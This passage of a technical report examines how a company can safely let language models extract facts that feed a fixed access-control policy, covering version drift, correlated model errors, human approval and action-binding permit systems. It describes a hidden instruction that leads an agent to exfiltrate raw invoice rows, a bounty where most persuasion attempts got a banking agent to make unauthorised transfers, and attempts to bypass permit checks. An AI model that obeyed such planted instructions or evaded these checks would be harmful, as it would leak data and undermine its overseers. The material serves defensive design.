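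The ratings also depended on what else the rating model was given. The later Opus version was more lenient than the earlier one when given only the critique, but 14 points harsher when also given the paper. A company that replaces its judge model therefore has to test the new one with exactly the inputs it will get in use.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether a model's decisions change over time while its name stays the same. Models decided whether to invest in start-ups with identical pitches, whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the test in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in all. The models received all the facts, so the study tested their judgment, though the decisions concerned venture funding, not access policies.

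After a year, only one of the four original models was still available in the same way under its old identifier. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage was about four fifths as large as before, and its overall pattern of bias had changed significantly. Providers had retired two of the others, and the fourth was no longer available through the route Facchini had used. Their successors had the same bias, but it differed in size and form. A general finding about a group of models may therefore last longer than a measurement of any one of them.

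Facchini distinguishes between replacing a model and changing how a provider serves it, for instance with new safety filters or default settings. Companies can guard against silent replacement by pinning the version, which means requesting an exact version instead of a general name that the provider can point to a newer model. Pinning doesn't necessarily prevent changes to filters or settings, and it works only until the provider retires the version. Facchini found that providers gave between zero and six months' notice of such changes, and that they missed the promised notice period in both cases that could be checked.

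Dana's company can also run a small set of verified emails through the live system every day. If the extracted facts change, the company can stop automatic approvals until someone has run the full test. It should also store the version identifier that comes with each response. For complete control, it could run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, with software that does the arithmetic the same way for every batch. It would then have to decide when to upgrade, and it would miss silent improvements like the one in Opus 4.6.

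### Changing the extractor under a fixed rule

Simpson and colleagues also ran an experiment with the same structure as Dana's system. A model read a text and filled in typed fields, and the Aethis engine applied a fixed rule to those fields. The experiment used nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal questions with known answers.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the engine got 94.8% of 949 cases right, compared with 91.8% for Sonnet answering the whole question alone. Most of that advantage came from three tasks that the team had chosen because their rules combine several conditions. On those tasks, the system with the engine was right and Sonnet alone was wrong in 22 cases, and the reverse happened once. On six tasks chosen at random, the counts were 22 and 14, a difference that could easily be chance. The team had also seen test cases from the three chosen tasks while refining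 its guidance for them, so the result on those tasks probably overstates the engine's advantage.

The researchers then replaced Sonnet with Opus 4.7 on two of the chosen tasks without changing the rules. One task is to determine whether a piece of evidence counts as hearsay, and the other is to determine whether a court has authority over a defendant.

| Task | Sonnet 4.6 alone | Sonnet 4.6 with engine | Opus 4.7 alone | Opus 4.7 with engine |
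|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay (94 cases) | 76.6% | 90.4% | 83.0% | 86.2% |
| Authority of the court (50 cases) | 92.0% | 98.0% | 92.0% | 98.0% |

On hearsay, the model that did better alone did worse as an extractor. The difference is only four cases, and the guidance may have suited Sonnet, the team's main extractor. Still, at least four decisions changed while the policy stayed the same. The number may be higher, because accuracy doesn't change when one mistake replaces another. For the same reason, decisions could also have changed on the second task, where the scores were identical.

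None of these studies varies repeated runs, paraphrased evidence and model versions at both layers of one access-control pipeline. The finding most likely to apply to access control is that a new version can change more decisions than a rerun, since Guo measured both on the same papers. The size of the change probably won't apply, because many papers are borderline and a slightly stricter reviewer rejects a lot of them, whereas "once legal has signed off" states its condition explicitly. Dana's company will probably have more trouble with emails like "Should be OK, I think", where a small shift in a model's caution can change the extracted value.

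When the policy is fixed, only variation in extraction matters, and there is little evidence on it. That evidence includes the criminal-court study, in which a model's labels matched each other more than they matched the correct labels, and the inconsistent labels that caused most of ConLeash's errors. The company has no published figure for how often paraphrasing an approval changes the result, so it will have to measure this itself.

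## Whether any model output reaches an effect without an independent check

However carefully Dana's company measures its extractor, the model will sometimes misread an email. The harm then depends on the safeguards between the wrong value and the customer database. The best safeguard is an independent check, which tests a model's output without relying on that model and is unlikely to fail for the same reason. To find where it lacks one, the company can trace every path from a model output to an effect, meaning any change outside the model, such as released data, a new permission or a sent message.

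### Auditing the paths

For each path, the company records the check, the information the check uses, who can alter that information, and what happens if the check misses an error or can't run. The table lists these details for Dana's request. In this example, the company has added some common conveniences to the basic design, such as storing facts for reuse.

| Path from model output to effect | Check | Information it uses | Who can alter that information | If the check fails |
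|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model reports an unconditional approval, and Cedar permits the query | schema only | the model's output | anyone who can write or forge the email | the gateway releases the data |
| The model reports the purpose as "audit" | schema only | the model's output | Dana | a false purpose satisfies the rule |
| The model omits the export field, and software fills in "no" | none | none | the engineer who chose the default | a request for an export passes as an ordinary read |
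| The model's reply doesn't fit the schema, and software asks again until one does | schema only | the latest reply | anyone who can write or forge the email | software discards accurate replies and keeps a wrong one |
| Software reuses facts that the model extracted earlier | expiry date | the stored date and the clock | engineers who run the store | a withdrawn approval still counts |
| A permit for one query also covers later queries | time limit on the session | the session record | engineers who run the gateway | Dana keeps her access after the audit ends |
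| A model drafts a Cedar rule | solver and human reviewer | written requirements | the policy team | every request that matches the faulty rule succeeds |
| A model summarises the email for a person who approves the request | the person | the model's summary | anyone who can write or forge the email | the person approves the model's mistake |
| The program that runs the model holds a database password | none | none | not applicable | the program reaches the data without asking Cedar |

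The password breaks complete mediation, and the company can fix that by taking it away. The other paths need more thought.

Retries look harmless because they only replace malformed replies. Suppose the schema allows "yes" or "no" for an unconditional approval. Given the manager's email, the model answers "yes, once legal has signed off" in 90% of runs, "no" in 6% and "yes" in 4%. The software rejects the long answer, although it is an accurate account of the email, and asks again. Among the replies it accepts, the share of wrong ones is:

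```
0.04 / (0.04 + 0.06) = 40%
```

Retrying has raised the risk from 4% to 40%. The company can avoid this by recording a malformed reply as "unclear" and having the policy deny the request or refer it to a person.

A default for a missing field also gives the engine a value that did not come from the request. Wu and colleagues forbid such silent repairs in their execution-grant design. Filling in a missing value, resolving a conflict or obtaining new evidence creates a new case, which the system must decide afresh.

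Stored facts and reused approvals can be right at first and become wrong later. The company should store each fact with an expiry date and a fingerprint of its source text, so that a changed email triggers a new extraction. It should do a fresh lookup each time for anything that can change without a new email, such as legal's sign-off. Approvals that cover later actions are already common in coding tools. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that Copilot CLI and Codex let users approve one action or grant broader permission for a session or longer. It also warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than growing trust, so five approvals from Dana's manager are weak evidence that he would approve a sixth request.

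A model-written rule deserves the closest review, because one mistake in it affects every later request that matches.

### Four things a check can establish

The word "checked" in an audit can mean very different things.

| What the check establishes | Question about Dana's email | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The output has the right form | Is "conditional" an allowed value? | the schema |
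| The quoted words exist | Does the email contain "once legal has signed off"? | a text search |
| The words support the fact | Do those words make the approval conditional? | a person or, less reliably, another model |
| The fact is true | Did the manager send this, and has legal signed off? | company records or the people concerned |

Many systems require a model to support its answer with a quotation. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this safeguard in a study of how AI agents handle material from others. In one experiment, agents played judges and wrote rulings after the researchers had planted a false procedural fact in one side's argument. In another, agents played parliamentary committee chairs and reported what witnesses had said. A separate model then labelled how each text treated the planted material, and had to quote the passage that supported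 its label.

Software found the quoted words in 3,811 of 3,832 judgments about rulings (99.5%) and in 3,572 of 3,840 judgments about committee reports (93.0%). The labelling model therefore rarely invented a quotation, but its labels could still be wrong, and a manager who saw "99.5% verified" on a dashboard could easily mistake that figure for the labels' accuracy. Three people labelled a sample of 100 rulings. The model had labelled 15 of these as stating the false fact as true, but a majority of the annotators confirmed only five of those labels. The sample deliberately included many rare labels, and the annotators often disagreed, so this result doesn't give a general error rate.

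Text that really appears in a document can even support the opposite of the conclusion drawn from it. Xie and colleagues also used simple text patterns, which flagged 396 rulings as adopting the false fact. The model relabelled 341 of these as correcting it, typically because the judge had quoted the error to reject it.

Under the researchers' matching rule, a quotation passed if its pieces appeared in the right order and each had at least 12 characters. Suppose Dana's manager had written, "She can have full access once legal has signed off, starting Monday." The quotation "She can have full access" followed by "starting Monday" would pass, even though it omits the condition that legal sign off first. The company should require one unbroken passage and have software extend it to the whole sentence before anyone relies on it.

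The system also needs a rule for when the search for a quotation fails. Xie and colleagues fell back on the label from the text patterns, which in four rulings wrongly recorded that the judge had adopted the false fact. For an access decision, a missing quotation should produce "unclear", and the email should go to a person. That would be about 5 in every 1,000 emails at the 99.5% success rate, and about 70 at 93.0%.

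Software can check some extracted items without any language model. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) had a model extract legal issues and citations from about 330,000 Italian tax-court decisions. A citation parser then read both the decision and the model's output, converted the citations to standard identifiers, and removed any that it couldn't find in the decision. This independently checks that a citation appears in the decision, but not that it supports the point the model attached to it. Dana's company could check ticket numbers the same way, and also look each one up in the ticket system.

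### Records as a check

A company record is the strongest check when it comes from someone with authority over the fact. For example, legal's own entry in a sign-off system can establish that legal agreed, which the manager's email can't do, however it is read.

A record is an independent check only if its content didn't come from the model. Suppose the model labels an approval "unconditional", software saves that label in the approvals database, and another program later looks up the approval there. The second program is reading the model's answer again, even though it finds it in a company record. Each record therefore needs a field for its source, and the policy should accept only sources that don't depend on the model.

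### Why two models can make the same mistake

When no record exists, the company might ask a second model to read the email. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how much two models' agreement is worth when both judge the same claims. They define false agreement as the event in which both models accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, its probability is:

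```
false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))
```

Suppose one model misreads a conditional approval as unconditional 10% of the time and another does so 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would make the mistake in 0.5% of cases. With a correlation of 0.25, the average Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' text answers, both would make it in 2.1% of cases, more than four times as often. The rate of shared errors can't exceed 5%, the error rate of the better model.

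The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on five sets of true and false statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two." After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, pairs of models jointly accepted 13.3% of the false claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The formula applies to Dana's company, but these rates probably don't, because reading an email is a different task and stronger models make fewer mistakes.

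Choosing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement in tests by Gorbett and colleagues. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement was slightly higher across families.

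They also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The company asks each model two opposite questions, such as whether the approval is unconditional and whether it depends on anything. A model that says yes to both must be wrong about one of them. The check misses errors when a model answers both questions wrongly, because those answers are consistent. In the researchers' example, two models both wrongly say yes to one question in 10 of 100 pairs. In six of those pairs, both also say yes to the opposite question, so the check detects only six of the 10 shared errors.

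*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) reports the same problem in a larger set of 71 models, tested on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Pairs of more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers allowed for a common developer. Having different developers is also poor evidence that two models are independent. One Google model and one from Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

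Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often selected a wrong answer instead. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

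Shared mistakes also occur in conventional software. Long before language models existed, some engineers proposed having separate teams write the same program and taking the majority output, on the assumption that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, then ran every program on a million random test cases.

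Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But several programs failed together far more often than independence would predict, and in some cases eight failed on the same input. Supporters of the method attacked the study, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone. For Dana's company, the hard parts are emails like "Should be OK, I think", which are likely to mislead several models at once.

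A verifier might also favour output from its own model family. In *Identity-cued scoring asymmetry in LLM verification of realist CMO extraction*, Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland (2026) had five extractor models read 74 items from a published research review and state the context in which a programme works, the mechanism and the outcome. Five verifier models, one from each family, then each scored every extraction from 0 to 3 for overall integrity.

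In four of the five comparisons, verifiers initially gave higher scores to extractors from their own model family. But some verifiers were stricter than others, by up to 0.43 points. After the researchers adjusted for strictness, the family advantage for three extractors was smaller than the variation in a verifier's own repeated scores. For the other two, they couldn't distinguish it from that variation. A company that changes its verifier should therefore worry more about strictness than about favouritism. The study measured bias in scoring but not whether verifiers and extractors make the same mistakes, and an unbiased verifier can still misread a sentence that the extractor also misread.

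A second model is therefore safest when it can block a request but not approve one alone. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals, and the lights turn red if their results differ. Dana's company could likewise ask the manager whenever its models disagree.

### What a person can check

A person can read the email and phone the manager, but rarely does either when responding to a prompt on a screen. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved dangerous commands that they should have refused. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better information helps.

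In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The recipient and the tool are acceptable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

Eighty volunteers each decided 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each used one of four interfaces.

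| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| the exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| those details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| the same information, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

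Better information cut unsafe approvals by more than half, but reviewers with the best interface still approved about one unsafe request in four. The benefit of organising the information is uncertain. After adjustment, the best interface reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. An employee who sees one bad request in a thousand would probably be less alert than the participants, who knew that their task was to review requests.

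The researchers separately tested the software that supplies the evidence. This software records what the agent did and which files came from which, and it detected 89.2% of violations. When it also blocked suspicious actions, the share of cases in which one agent completed an unsafe action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. That test used different cases and no human reviewers, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest a company shouldn't rely on a person to check anything software can trace.

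The same weaknesses appear in ordinary use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a person who approves `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code that script contains.

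For Dana's request, a prompt that reads "Approval: unconditional. Release data?" gives the reviewer no evidence for checking the model's answer. A summary may not help, because models tend to drop qualifications. In the committee experiment, Xie and colleagues attached two limitations, such as a small sample, to each witness's claim. The agents dropped both in 39% of the claims they cited, though the exact rate is uncertain because the annotators disagreed widely about when a limitation was lost. A summary of Dana's request could similarly omit "once legal has signed off". The reviewer should see the original email, legal's current status and the exact query that will run.

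Better still, the software can ask the manager himself, "Dana will get access now, without waiting for legal. Is that right?"

### Enforcing the decision at the moment of action

A correct approval can still fail to protect the data if software then runs a different query, or runs the approved one after circumstances have changed. Three systems published in 2026 address this by tying a decision to the action it covers.

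*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a signed credential that ties an agent's identity to a list of permitted actions and limits, such as a maximum payment. Before every tool call, a hook in the agent's software pauses the call and sends it to a policy engine. The engine denies the call if any details are missing or malformed, if the passport is inactive or doesn't list the action, if no policy covers the action, or if the call breaks a rule. The median decision takes 53 milliseconds, and the system signs a record of each decision.

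Uchibeke's company tested the system by offering $5,000 to anyone who could talk an AI banking agent into an unauthorised transfer. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%). Under the strictest policy, none of 879 did, but its passport listed no permitted actions and had a limit of $0, so a system that refused every transfer would have scored the same. The result shows that persuading the model didn't get people past the hook, but not how well a policy can separate legitimate transfers from fraudulent ones. Uchibeke also notes that the protection fails if an attacker controls the software that calls the hook, and that the reference version can't yet refer cases to a person.

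*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) ties permission more tightly to a single action. The system first rewrites each proposed action in a standard form, so that requests with the same content in a different order are treated as identical. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the action does. If the policy allows the action, the system issues a signed permit containing this hash, the policy version and a fingerprint of the system's current state. The component that carries out actions rejects any action without a matching permit.

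| Attempt to get around the system | Tries | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| call the tool directly | 10,000 | 0 |
| reach the tool through different client software | 10,000 | 0 |
| use an old permit for a new action | 10,000 | 0 |
| use a permit from an outdated policy | 50,000 | 0 |
| send one request many times at once to make it run twice | 1,000,000 | 0 |

In 200 further tests with timeouts or an emergency stop, the system always denied or postponed the action. Fatmi ran all the tests on one computer with purpose-built software, so they don't show what would happen in a company where some tools never request a permit. Fatmi also reports 99.93% coverage in normal operation, defining coverage as the share of attempts that either had a valid permit or did not run. Taken literally, this means 7 in every 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit, which is hard to reconcile with the zeros. Fatmi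 attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced in the test.

Wu and colleagues tie their single-use grant to the most details: one exact action, the user's structured instruction, the versions of a root policy and an operational policy, the evidence, the context and the time. The operational policy can add to the root policy's requirements but not remove them. The system allows an action only if all required evidence is valid, and denies it if any is unknown, missing, expired or conflicting. In their example, a grant to send 7,500 units of a digital currency to Alice becomes useless if anyone changes the recipient to Bob.

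Besides the trials of simultaneous use, Wu and colleagues ran 34 tests of decisions and 15 of how grants behave when something changes or expires. All the results matched the specification. In 100 races between using a grant and revoking it, no action ran after a revocation. A second program recomputed each decision without calling the first, which revealed during development that the two classified an empty target differently. Both programs use the same code to put inputs into standard form, so a mistake there could affect both.

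Any of these systems could help Dana's company. For example, a grant tied to the exact query would stop Dana from using permission to read one table to export another, and her access would end if the policy changed before she used the grant. But if the model wrongly reports "unconditional" and the company accepts that value as valid evidence, the system would bind the false fact to the right query, sign the result and make sure the query ran only once. None of the three papers claims to prevent this. Uchibeke's engine evaluates actions, not content, Fatmi excludes the interpretation of meaning, and Wu and colleagues don't try to establish whether evidence is true.

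### When one extracted fact decides

A fixed policy doesn't solve this problem either. In Dana's case, the other four conditions hold, so the Cedar rule reduces to a single value:

```
true && true && approval_unconditional && true && true
    =  approval_unconditional
```

The company wrote the rule and Cedar applies it correctly, but the value the model outputs determines the result for this request. If nobody checks that value, the model has in effect made the decision.

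Supporters of extraction can reply that it loses its benefit if every fact has to be checked. A person who has to read each email to confirm three values might as well fill them in. The delay would return, along with the fatigue that makes human approval unreliable.

A reasonable compromise is to check only the facts that could turn a denial into a permit. The software can identify them by running the policy more than once:

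1. Apply the policy to the facts as the model reported them. If the result is a denial, deny the request and tell the requester which condition failed.
2. If the result is a permit, apply the policy again to every combination of values that the unchecked facts could have. If it permits the request every time, no mistake by the model could matter, and the request can go ahead.
3. Otherwise, check the facts that matter, and permit the request only when no remaining mistake could change the result.

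The model can return 12 combinations of values for Dana's request. Only two lead to access, so the other ten need no check. When the model returns one of those two, the software can look up the ticket number to confirm the purpose. The gateway can block exports under this permission, so the export value no longer matters. Only the approval remains, and the company can check it by consulting a record from legal or asking the manager.

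If the policy also let anyone on the audit team read the database without an approval, a team member's request would pass without any check of the email, because the company's own records would be enough.

The software has to work this out from the policy, since a false "no" can also give someone access, as it can for the export field. The company should repeat the analysis whenever it changes a rule, because a fact that made no difference before may decide cases now.

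How much work this saves depends on how many requests are denied. If the model's facts lead to a denial in 40 of 100 cases, the company has to check up to 60. If nearly all requests are legitimate, it has to check nearly all of them, and it saves work mainly by asking the manager one precise question instead of having someone process the whole request.

The compromise also leaves false denials unchecked. Dana can dispute a refusal because the company tells her which condition failed, but other people may give up or find a way around the system. The company should have someone read a random sample of denied requests, because otherwise it will learn only about the mistakes people complain about.
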